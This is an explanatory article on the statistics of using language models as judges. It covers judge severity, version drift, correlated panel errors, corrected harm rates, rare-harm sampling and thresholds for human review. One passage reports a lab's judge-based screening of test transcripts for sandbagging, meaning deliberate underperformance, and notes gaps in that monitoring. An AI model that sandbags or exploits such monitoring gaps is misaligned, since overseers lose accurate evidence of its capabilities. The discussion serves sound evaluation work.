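A judge can also be too harsh or too lenient on everything, and editing single features won't reveal that. Researchers who study human examiners call this severity. They also look for halo, where an overall impression of a piece of work raises or lowers all its subscores.

The audit *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) tested for both. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Brazilian practice essays for a national school exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 essays in English. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, but the evidence for this is the author's own version records, because the public copy went online afterwards.

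| Judge | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation with human scores, but their average scores are 149 points apart. Correlation can't reveal this gap because it stays the same when 150 points are subtracted from every essay's score. The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from websites that correct practice essays, with no information about who gave them, so they are weak evidence of which judge is right. The 219-point gap between the harshest and most lenient judges doesn't depend on those human scores. On the English essays, two trained raters differed in average severity by about 1 percent of the scale, while the judges spanned 15 to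 33 percent. Eleven judges would be expected to span a wider range than two raters, but the judges' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times as large.

The judges were very consistent with themselves. For nine of the twelve, at least 80 percent of the variation in scores from a single run came from differences between the essays rather than noise, and the other three reached this level with two runs. But they were less accurate than people. On each of four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli compared the judges' typical error with the typical gap between the two trained raters. Even with scores averaged over three runs, the best judge's error was smaller than that gap on only one set.

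Subtracting a judge's average error only partly corrects its scores. With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all the Brazilian essays passed under human scoring but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. After a correction based on 100 human-scored essays, that share fell to 10 percent, but the share Nova Lite wrongly passed rose from 1 to 16 percent. One reason may be that a judge's severity can vary with the quality of the essay. On two of the four English sets, the judges were harsher on better essays, and on another they were harsher on weaker ones.

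In Sunkavalli's planned comparison, judges appeared to show more halo than trained raters, but the judges had scored Brazilian essays and the raters English ones. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same essays, no judge showed more halo than the worse of the two raters. Sunkavalli considers the question open, partly because this second comparison was not planned. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo in six cheap judges, which is another reason to have a judge assess one rubric item at a time.

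### A new version is a new instrument

The audit also compared five older models with their successors, and in all five cases the average score shifted by more than chance would explain. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score of the Brazilian essays by 133 points, while moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. The smallest shift was 19 points, between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A school that graded with Sonnet 4.5 one year and 4.6 the next would see its pupils' scores fall steeply even if their writing had not changed.

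In July 2026, Yang and colleagues compared judges on fixed answers from four datasets. They tested whether accuracy changed at each step up through four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax. Only two of the 18 tests showed a clear improvement, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before it.

The two studies are compatible. Yang and colleagues mostly had judges choose the better of two answers, and a judge that becomes harsher on both will usually make the same choice. Their test also looks for a net change in accuracy, which can be zero if a new version of the judge corrects 30 wrong verdicts and gets 30 others wrong that were previously right. A hospital that grades single briefs against a pass mark needs both the judge's harshness and its individual verdicts to stay stable, and such a test measures neither.

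An evaluator can check a new version by scoring a common set of items with both:

1. Keep a fixed set of outputs with expert labels, including borderline and dangerous ones.
2. Before switching, score the whole set with both versions, using the same prompt, rubric and settings.
3. Calculate the average difference per item, and count the changed verdicts in each direction. Compare both with what happens when the old version runs twice.
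4. Measure the new version's errors against the expert labels, and set its pass mark again.
5. Rescore the earlier outputs with the new version, or mark a break in the results.

The number of items needed depends on the smallest shift that matters. If *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions' scores and *d* is that shift, about 8 × (*s*/*d*)² items give an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 4-point shift takes about 50 briefs. In the audit, 20 common essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86 percent of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100. These numbers apply to average scores. Checking whether the new version misses dangerous cases more often takes many more of those cases.

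The comparison has to happen while the old version is still available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the audit, after the provider classed it as a legacy model. A provider may also change what runs under the same model name without announcing a new version, so it makes sense to rescore the common set on a schedule.

### When a panel of judges helps

Using several judges reduces errors only if they make different ones. Suppose two judges each miss 10 percent of harmful replies, and a person reviews any reply that either one flags. A harmful reply then gets through only if both judges miss it. If each misses a share *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is:

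p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With independent errors, this is 0.1² = 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5 percent. The table also shows a majority vote of three such judges, calculated with the statistical model that Yang and colleagues use for correlated votes.

| Correlation between errors | Both of two judges miss | At least two of three judges miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.8% |
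| 0.2 | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 8.8% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 10.0% |

Reviewing everything that either judge flags also produces more false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless replies, together they flag 19 percent when their errors are independent and 14.5 percent when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

In practice, errors are correlated. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated votes by one judge, which is why repeating the vote barely improved accuracy. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors. In SAGE, a panel of three strong judges was inconsistent on 24.5 percent of the hard pairs, compared with 25.0 percent for its best member. A panel of three weaker judges was inconsistent on 40.0 percent, compared with 41.5 percent for its best member. A panel is a better choice than an average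 member, but these gains over the best member are small for three times the cost.

Having the judges debate is no more promising. In most of SAGE's comparisons, debate between copies of one model made the verdicts less consistent. Yang and colleagues saw large gains when a weak judge debated with a strong one, but the strong judge did as well alone. On LLMBar, Qwen3 4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7 percent accuracy, and GLM-5.1 alone reached 90.0 percent. The software used in the study also recorded unreadable first-round replies as votes for the first answer and didn't log how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

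An evaluator can measure the correlation between judges' errors on outputs that experts have labelled harmful. Suppose two judges each miss 20 of 200 such outputs, and 11 of the misses are the same. The joint miss rate is 5.5 percent, so the correlation is (0.055 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09 = 0.5. The evaluator should measure the correlation separately on harmless outputs, because judges may share their misses but not their false alarms.

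The most accurate second judge isn't always the best one to add. If the first judge misses 10 percent of errors, a second that also misses 10 percent, and whose misses correlate at 0.5 with the first's, leaves 5.5 percent undetected, while one that misses 15 percent independently of the first leaves only 1.5 percent. Models from different providers may still miss most of the same errors if they read the same material, so a second check that also sees the patient's record could add more than another judge of the York briefs.

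## Estimating how often harm occurs

Once a hospital or developer knows how often its judge misses harm and how often it raises false alarms, it can use those two rates to correct the share of outputs the judge flags. This works reasonably well when harm is common, but when harm is rare, most flags are false alarms, and experts have to read some of the outputs.

### The correction formula

The judge flags a share of the harmful outputs equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the harmless ones equal to 1 − specificity. Together these make up the flagged share:

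flagged share = sensitivity × harm rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − harm rate)

Solving for the harm rate gives:

harm rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to judges. The earlier judge flagged 12 of 20 harmful replies and 8 of 180 harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 60 percent and its specificity is 95.56 percent. If it flags 800 of 10,000 new replies, the formula gives (0.08 + 0.9556 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.9556 − 1) = 0.064, so about 640 replies are harmful. The judge would have caught 384 of them and flagged 416 harmless ones.

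The raw figure of 8 percent is too high here, but a raw figure can also be too low. If 30 percent of the replies were harmful, the same judge would flag only 21 percent.

The two error rates already include the judge's run-to-run variation if the evaluator measured them on comparable items and under the same protocol used for new outputs. Suppose a judge flags half of the harmful outputs on every run and the other half on 80 percent of runs. Its sensitivity on a single run is 90 percent, and all of its misses come from noise. Adding a separate allowance for noise would count it twice. With a majority vote of five runs, the same judge's sensitivity is 97 percent, but an evaluator can use that figure only if they also take a majority vote of five runs on every new output.

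### The uncertainty of a corrected rate

The error rates are themselves estimates, so the corrected rate inherits their uncertainty. Let *F* be the flagged share of *N* outputs and *R* the harm rate. Let *S* be the sensitivity, measured on *H* harmful outputs, and *T* the specificity, measured on *L* harmless ones. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[F(1 − F)/N + R² × S(1 − S)/H + (1 − R)² × T(1 − T)/L] ÷ (S + T − 1)²

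For the judge above, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 12 percent. Nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 180 harmless labels. Only 3 percent comes from the limited number of new replies, so scoring a million of them would still leave a standard error of 2.9 points.

Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval for small samples, for example by adding one success and one failure to each count of labels. In their simulations, with 1,000 outputs and 200 labels, intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time.

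An evaluator can also get the interval by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. The judge had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. A program redrew the papers and both error rates at random 10,000 times, applied the formula each time, and took the middle 95 percent of the results. When the share of pairs the judge called similar was below its false-alarm rate of 3.2 percent, the formula gave a negative rate, which the researchers set to zero. Such a zero doesn't mean that there were no similar pairs.

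The formula's denominator measures how well the judge separates harmful from harmless outputs. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags both equally often. If it is 0.1, every error in the numerator becomes ten times as large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports that when Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Correcting both models' results with the judge's error rates on only one model's answers can reverse the comparison, and in one subject this put the worse model ahead with high confidence.

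Lee and colleagues defend reusing a judge's error rates, provided that its verdict depends only on whether the answer is right. The biology case shows that this condition can fail. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the condition can't be taken for granted with agents either, because a judge's errors may depend on the course of action it is reading about. That argument is mathematical and has not yet been tested on real agents.

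### When harm is rare

Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. It correctly flags 9 of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. The judge flags about 1.09 percent of all outputs, which is about eleven times the true rate of 0.1 percent.

The formula gives (0.0109 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, or 0.1 percent, which is the true rate. But a real evaluator doesn't know that the specificity is exactly 99 percent. If experts labelled 500 harmless outputs to estimate it, the judge would wrongly flag about five, but could easily flag three or seven.

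| False alarms among 500 harmless outputs | Estimated specificity | Estimated number harmful in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.4% | 55 |
| 4 | 99.2% | 33 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 10 |
| 6 | 98.8% | −12 |
| 7 | 98.6% | −35 |

The standard error of the specificity alone adds about 0.5 percentage points of uncertainty, five times the harm rate. Reducing this to 0.05 points would require labeling 50,000 harmless outputs, so it would be less work for the experts to read all 10,000 outputs.

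The same problem occurs in real evaluations. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected a judge's figures for how often language models recommend titles that aren't in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

An evaluator who doesn't trust the specificity estimate can still calculate an upper limit on the harm rate. False alarms only add flags, so, apart from sampling error, the harm rate can't be higher than the flagged share divided by the sensitivity. In the example, that limit is 1.09 percent ÷ 0.9, or about 1.2 percent.

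This limit is only as reliable as the estimate of sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored agents handling transactions. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the correction formula estimates a defect rate of zero or less for any specificity, so it can't recover the missed defects.

### Reading the flags and a sample of the rest

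When harm is rare, it is better to have experts read every flagged output and a random sample of the rest. In the example, they read the 109 flagged outputs, confirm 9 as harmful, and remove the 100 false alarms from the count.

One of the remaining 9,891 outputs is harmful, and a random sample of 1,000 will miss it about nine times out of ten, so finding no harm in the sample doesn't prove that there is none in the rest. If 0.3 percent of the unflagged outputs were harmful, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 5 percent of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05). At 95 percent confidence, then, up to about 0.3 percent of the unflagged outputs, or 30, could be harmful. This puts the total number of harmful outputs between 9 and 39, or 0.09 to 0.39 percent of all outputs.

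That range applies to these 10,000 outputs. Another 10,000 from the same system might contain more harm by chance, so a cautious upper limit is just over 0.5 percent.

The judge is very useful for finding harm here. Nine of the 109 outputs it flagged were harmful, whereas a random sample of 109 outputs would have about a one in ten chance of including a harmful one. But nearly all of the remaining uncertainty is about the outputs it didn't flag, and the judge can't reduce that uncertainty without a trustworthy estimate of its sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs it flags.

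If the evaluator knows roughly what share of harmful outputs the judge catches (its sensitivity), dividing the confirmed cases by that share gives a much tighter estimate. If the judge caught 90 of 100 known harmful outputs, nine confirmed cases imply about 10 harmful outputs (9 ÷ 0.9). The judge's sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 83 percent, but that would raise the estimate only to 11. However, the known cases may be easier to catch than the real ones. If half of the real harms were omissions that the judge always missed, its true sensitivity would be 45 percent and the estimate would be 20. The evaluator can use the division for a best estimate and the random sample to check it.

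Experts can sample unflagged outputs at different rates, as long as they know the rates. For example, they might read half of the borderline outputs and a tenth of the others. Each harmful output they find then counts as two if it was borderline and as ten if it wasn't.

### Claims of very low risk

If a random sample of *n* outputs contains no harmful ones, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate of harm is below about 3/*n*. Halving the claimed rate therefore doubles the required sample.

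| Claim: harm in at most | Random outputs that experts must read without finding harm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |

The hospital claimed that at most 1 in 1,000 briefs graded High omits a critical item. At five minutes per brief and $500 an hour, as in the Metric Match example, checking 3,000 briefs would take 250 hours and cost $125,000. A good system could still fail, because even if the true rate were 1 in 2,000, half the limit, a sample of 3,000 would contain no omissions only 22 percent of the time. The hospital could instead allow one omission and read about 4,750 briefs, or make a weaker claim.

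Much smaller risks can matter for a widely used chatbot. With ten million conversations a day, harm in one of every 100,000 means 100 cases a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where ordinary sampling takes too much computation to be practical.

Researchers are working on more efficient sampling. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have a model write many replies and regularly shift effort to the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the rare event. They weight the replies so that these are not overcounted. In their safety tests, this method gave more reliable estimates than ordinary sampling.

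These methods reduce the number of replies a model has to generate, but a developer still needs a way to recognise the harm. A judge with a specificity of 99.99 percent wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless replies. If 1 in 100,000 replies is harmful, there are about ten false alarms for every real case, so more efficient sampling would mostly improve the estimate of the false-alarm rate. For harms this rare, the percentage of replies a judge flags can't alone support a claim about how often the harm occurs. A developer would need a reliable program to detect the harm, or experts to read the flagged replies and an enormous sample of the rest.

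### Prediction-powered inference

When harm is more common, evaluators can combine many judge scores with a few expert labels. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this without estimating sensitivity or specificity. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies this method to AI evaluation.

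Suppose experts label a random sample of 500 outputs and call 100 of them harmful. The judge flags 90 of those 100 and 40 of the 400 harmless ones. It therefore flags 26 percent of the sample, 6 points more than the experts' 20 percent. If the judge flags 27 percent of another 10,000 outputs, the evaluator subtracts the same 6 points and estimates that 21 percent are harmful.

A tuned version, PPI++, controls how much the judge's scores count:

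estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the other outputs − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the experts'. Here it is about 0.63, which gives an estimate of 20 + 0.63 × (27 − 26) = 20.6 percent.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues derive the variance of each method. The table applies their formulas to 10,000 judged outputs and 500 expert labels. In the first case, 20 percent of outputs are harmful and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent. The second case is the rare-harm example, where the correction formula uses labels for 500 harmless outputs and assumes the sensitivity is known.

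| Method | Standard error, 20% harmful | Standard error, 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 1.8 points | 0.14 points |
| Correction formula | 1.8 points | 0.51 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 1.5 points | 0.46 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 1.3 points | 0.14 points |

In the first case, tuning makes 500 labels as informative as about 1,000 labels without a judge. In the second, the plain method's estimate is more than three times as uncertain as an estimate from the labels alone. The tuned method gives the judge's scores little weight and reduces the variance by only 7 percent compared with using the labels alone. Even an error of 0.14 percentage points is larger than the harm rate, and 500 random outputs have a 61 percent chance of containing no harm.

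With unlimited judge scores, the tuned method reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. The reduction is 53 percent in the first case and 7 percent in the second. Halving the number of labels in the rare-harm case would require a judge that wrongly flags only about 7 in every 10,000 harmless outputs instead of 100.

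Prediction-powered inference also needs a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. Suppose the evaluator added harmful cases to the 500 until half the sample was harmful. With error rates of 10 percent each, the judge's misses and false alarms would cancel out in the sample. The plain method would then leave a raw rate of 26 percent unchanged, although the true rate is 20 percent. The correction formula would still give 20 percent, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it when the labelled set has a different share of harm from the outputs being evaluated. An evaluator who knows how the extra cases were selected can also correct for them with weights.

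When experts check outputs chosen at random with known probabilities, a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a method of this kind in simulations. In separate tests, the judges were all biased in the same direction, shared most of their errors, or all failed on the same 8 percent of items. The confidence intervals remained valid each time, even when the evaluator kept checking the results and stopped as soon as the estimate was precise enough.

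### When a judge stops saving labels

If experts have time for a fixed number of labels, they can use them to measure the judge's errors or to estimate the harm rate directly. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, calculated in October when each option is better. With the same letters as before, the number of labels needed without a judge, divided by the number needed to calibrate one, is:

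R(1 − R) × (S + T − 1)² ÷ [R√(S(1 − S)) + (1 − R)√(T(1 − T))]²

Using the judge saves labels only if this ratio is above 1. With 20 percent harm and the 90 percent judge, the ratio is 1.14, so the saving is small. In the rare-harm example it is 0.08, so using the judge takes 12.6 times as many labels as working without it. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 99 percent saves labels only if more than about 1 percent of outputs are harmful. As a rule of thumb, when harm is rare, the judge's false-alarm rate has to be lower than the harm rate for the judge to save labels.

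The researchers tested this on two multiple-choice benchmarks with known answers. Each of eight models judged whether the other seven had answered correctly, which made 56 pairs per benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, the ratio was above 1 for only 6 pairs. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, no pair had a ratio as high as 1.

Some of the judges that failed looked accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84 percent of the time about GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro, but its ratio was 0.25, so using it required four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answers 80.5 percent of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be right just as often. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, with a ratio of 1.45.

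Lee and colleagues found much the same when they compared seven judges with users' votes on chatbot answers. None of the judges reduced the number of human labels needed, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did reduce that number.

Choi and colleagues also counted the price of the judge's calls. For the six pairs with a ratio above 1, the judge became cheaper once a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairs. An expert label at $42 exceeds all six thresholds. Cheaper judge calls can't help the other 50 pairs, because measuring the judge's errors takes too many labels.

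The real savings would be smaller because the calculation leaves out the work of finding enough harmful examples to measure sensitivity. The comparison also covers only the correction formula. Tuned prediction-powered inference can reduce the judge's weight to almost nothing, so a poor judge worsens the estimate much less, though choosing that weight from few labels adds some error. Neither benchmark contains data on harm.

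The same study shows another way to use unreliable scores. The models reported their confidence in each answer, and most were badly overconfident. The study used confidence only to sort GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers into groups, then checked a random sample from each. With 200 labels divided in proportion to group size, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a plain random sample. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.6 points, because many labels went to tiny groups. A hospital could group briefs by the judge's score in the same way, without assuming that the score is right.

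### Errors in the expert labels

All of these methods treat the expert label as the truth. Choi and colleagues show that experts' mistakes distort an estimated rate the same way a judge's mistakes do. If 0.1 percent of outputs are harmful, and experts miss 5 percent of those and wrongly flag 0.5 percent of the harmless ones, they would report a rate of 0.59 percent, nearly six times the true rate.

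When harm is rare, experts' false alarms take fairly little work to correct, because a second expert has to recheck only the few outputs that the first called harmful. Missed harm is harder to correct. If experts catch only half of the omissions in the briefs they read, finding none in 1,000 briefs supports an upper limit of 0.6 percent on the omission rate, instead of 0.3 percent.

Experts can estimate their own error rates by labeling a random part of the sample twice and having a panel settle the differences. The same correction formula then applies to their labels. It can also separate the judge's errors from the experts', but only if the two make mistakes independently. If both overlook old bleomycin treatments, no formula can recover the missed cases. If the experts' reliability is unknown, one label per output isn't enough to determine the true rate.

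### What a system card and official guidance report

AI companies publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, from 2025, gives Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless response rate of 98.76 percent (± 0.29) on requests that break the company's rules. The model's two modes scored 98.45 (± 0.46) and 99.06 (± 0.36). If these are 95 percent margins, the margins for the two modes are what the simple sampling formula gives for about 2,800 responses each, so they probably don't account for grading errors.

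Those errors could matter more than the margin. If a judge with 99 percent specificity and 90 percent sensitivity flagged 1.24 percent of responses, only about 0.3 percent would be harmful. If the judge raised no false alarms but missed half of the harmful responses, the true figure would be 2.5 percent. In July 2026, Anthropic again described "high harmless response rates" in its system card for Claude Opus 5.

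The 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes one judge-based check in more detail. Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests for dangerous capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each one for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, and for anything else that seemed concerning. A researcher then followed up on the transcripts that scored above set thresholds.

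That covers the first half of the plan for rare harm, in which people read the flagged transcripts. The passage gives no error rates for Sonnet 4.5 and doesn't mention anyone reading transcripts that scored below the thresholds. If the researcher confirmed no sandbagging, the sample would support an upper limit of 0.3 percent on its rate only if the judge missed no cases, and 0.6 percent if it missed half. The transcripts also came from the final model, two unfinished versions and a version trained only to be helpful, so a single rate wouldn't describe the model that Anthropic released.

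Official guidance is more demanding. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, builds on a US draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network's guidance recommends that evaluators compare a judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample, report uncertainty, for example with confidence intervals, and keep the judge's logs. It also suggests measuring agreement between raters and using prediction-powered inference.

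The document doesn't call for separate rates of misses and false alarms, or require the interval to account for the judge's errors. An evaluator could follow it and still publish a margin of error that reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. A representative sample may also contain too few harmful cases to measure the judge's sensitivity. The document reports no safety rates and is mainly about tests of what models can do. Tests of safeguards and of how models tend to behave are outside its scope, though its advice on judges would apply to them too.

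A developer could report the rare-harm example like this: "The judge flagged 109 of 10,000 outputs. Experts read all 109 and confirmed 9 as harmful. They found no harm in a random sample of 1,000 of the other 9,891. At 95 percent confidence, at most 39 of the 10,000 outputs were harmful, assuming the experts missed nothing."

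## Deciding single cases and when a human must look

A hospital can know that at most 39 of 10,000 outputs are harmful without knowing which ones, but an anaesthetist needs to know whether a particular patient's brief is one of them. Suppose a judge passes 20 incomplete briefs and fails 20 complete ones. The errors cancel, so the pass rate is right, but 20 patients go into surgery with a hazard missing from their briefs. The correction formula adjusts only the rate and doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong.

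An average can also hide which patients are most at risk. In the earlier example, 20 of the 8,840 briefs graded High were incomplete, or about 1 in 440. If 100 of the 8,840 were for patients who had once had bleomycin, and 10 of those 100 were incomplete, the rate would be 1 in 10 for that group and about 1 in 870 for everyone else, even though all the briefs had the same grade.

### Signals for human review

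The hospital can let the judge decide some cases and send the rest to a person. Five signals can help the hospital choose which cases to send, but each one misses some errors.

| Signal | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the same judge disagree | Close calls that chance decided | Mistakes the judge makes every time |
| Different judges disagree | Mistakes that only some judges make | Omissions and biases that the judges share |
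| The score is near the pass mark | Verdicts that a small scoring error would reverse | Large scoring errors |
| Evidence is missing | Verdicts with nothing in the record to support them | Passages that the judge misread, and facts nobody looked for |
| The possible outcome is severe | Dangerous mistakes, even if the judge is confident | Dangers that aren't on the hospital's list |

Agreement between runs can be a poor guide to which verdicts are right. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had two judges each compare pairs of chatbot answers five times, and measured how often a right verdict had more agreement behind it than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent, and agreement did no better in five of six tests. The judges' stated numerical confidence scored 45 to 50 percent on the same measure. The probability the model assigned to its verdict was more useful, at 66 to 80 percent.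 All the judges were open models that are now well out of date, so newer ones may behave differently.

The hospital can use the measured noise to set the width of the review band around the pass mark. If a brief's score has a standard error of 2 points and the pass mark is 90, people could review everything from 86 to 94. A brief that deserves less than 90 would then score above 94 only about 2 percent of the time. But the band accounts only for noise, so it would miss the briefs with bleomycin omissions in the York example, which could score 97 or even 100.

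A program can easily detect some missing evidence, such as a quotation that isn't in the record or a reply without a readable verdict. A missing document is harder to detect because the program needs a rule about which documents a patient should have, such as a treatment summary for anyone who has seen an oncologist.

A severe potential error is a reason for a person to review a case, even when nothing suggests that an error has occurred. Clegg and colleagues send a case to a person when a brief misses a critical rule, but the hospital could also have a person read every brief for a patient who has had chemotherapy. This would catch an omission that all the agents and judges miss, if the record mentions the treatment and the person reads the record.

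### Wrong verdicts that judges agree on

In October 2026, Ba and colleagues published SCUR, a risk score for individual verdicts by a panel of judges. It needs no expert labels and works as follows:

1. Several judges each choose between two answers. On some datasets, they also do so with the answers swapped or the rubric reworded. The software records the probability each judge assigns to its choice.
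2. A statistical model estimates how strongly the panel prefers one answer, how closely each judge follows the panel, and how much each change to the prompt shifts the verdicts.
3. For each item, the model predicts each judge's probability from the other judges' responses.
4. The software calculates three signals. One is how close the panel's predicted preference is to an even split. Another rises when judges are unsure or depart from their predicted probabilities. The last is how much changes to the prompt shift the preference.
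5. It converts each signal to a percentile among other unlabelled items and combines them.

With the percentiles written as *u*, *c* and *s*, the score is:

risk = 1 − ∛[(1 − u) × (1 − c) × (1 − s)]

One item had percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which gives a risk of 0.79. Three of the five judges had agreed on the wrong verdict.

The researchers tested SCUR on five datasets, using half of each to fit the model, 30 percent for the percentiles and 20 percent for testing. They repeated this with five random splits. The table shows how often the majority verdict was wrong, first for all test items and then for the half that each method rated least risky. The simpler method averages the judges' probabilities and treats an average near 50 percent as risky.

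| Dataset | Judges | All items | Safer half, simple average | Safer half, SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (users' preferences) | 17 | 34.3% | 22.9% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 6 | 19.4% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 17 | 23.0% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 5 | 37.1% | 29.0% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² (preferences) | 5 | 21.0% | 19.0% | 16.0% |

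SCUR did better on every dataset, but the difference on HaluEval is smaller than the variation between splits. The LLMEval² test sets had only 40 items each. On Chatbot Arena, some of the judgments counted as errors may be differences in taste.

SCUR's main advantage is that it can detect risk that a count of votes can't. When a right verdict and a wrong one were both unanimous, SCUR gave the wrong one the higher risk 69 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the judges' average confidence and 50 percent for counting votes. In one Chatbot Arena case, all 17 judges chose the answer that the user had rejected. SCUR gave that verdict a risk of 0.97 because the judges' preference was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers.

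If all the judges overlook an omission and confidently pass the brief under every prompt, all three signals are low. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, especially when judges share systematic errors. The score only ranks cases by risk, so the hospital would need expert labels to find out how many errors remain below any given score.

### Working out a threshold

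Suppose experts have labelled 1,000 cases and the judge was wrong on 50 of them. The hospital sorts the cases by the judge's certainty and has people review the least certain 200. They find 35 of the errors, whereas a random 200 would contain about 10. The hospital accepts the other 800 cases without review, and 15 of them are wrong, which is an error rate of 1.9 percent instead of 5 percent.

Those 15 are the errors the judge made with the most confidence, and some of them may be the most dangerous. Suppose 5 of the original 50 errors could have killed a patient. The table uses invented numbers to compare two ways to use the same 200 reviews.

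| Cases reviewed | Errors caught | Errors left | Severe errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 least certain | 35 | 15 | 3 |
| The 150 least certain, plus 50 patients with a high-risk treatment | 30 | 20 | 0 |

The second plan leaves more errors but is clearly better for the patients, because a wrong date in a brief matters far less than a missing bleomycin treatment. The figures in both rows are correct only if reviewers notice every error in what they check. If they overlook a tenth of the 35 errors, three or four more get through.

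### Abstaining with a stated error limit

When a judge abstains, it gives no verdict and the case goes to a person. SCOPE sets the threshold for abstaining so that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen limit. The judge compares two answers in both orders, and the software averages the probabilities. If the judge gives answer A a 90 percent chance of being better when A comes first and 40 percent when it comes second, the average is 65 percent, so the verdict counts as uncertain. The software then accepts as many verdicts as it can while meeting this condition on a set of labelled cases:

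(wrong accepted verdicts + 1) ÷ accepted verdicts ≤ limit

The extra 1 allows for the next verdict being wrong. In the example with 1,000 cases, (15 + 1) ÷ 800 is exactly 2 percent, so the hospital could accept future verdicts at that threshold if its limit were 2 percent. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would require at least 1,000 accepted verdicts with no errors.

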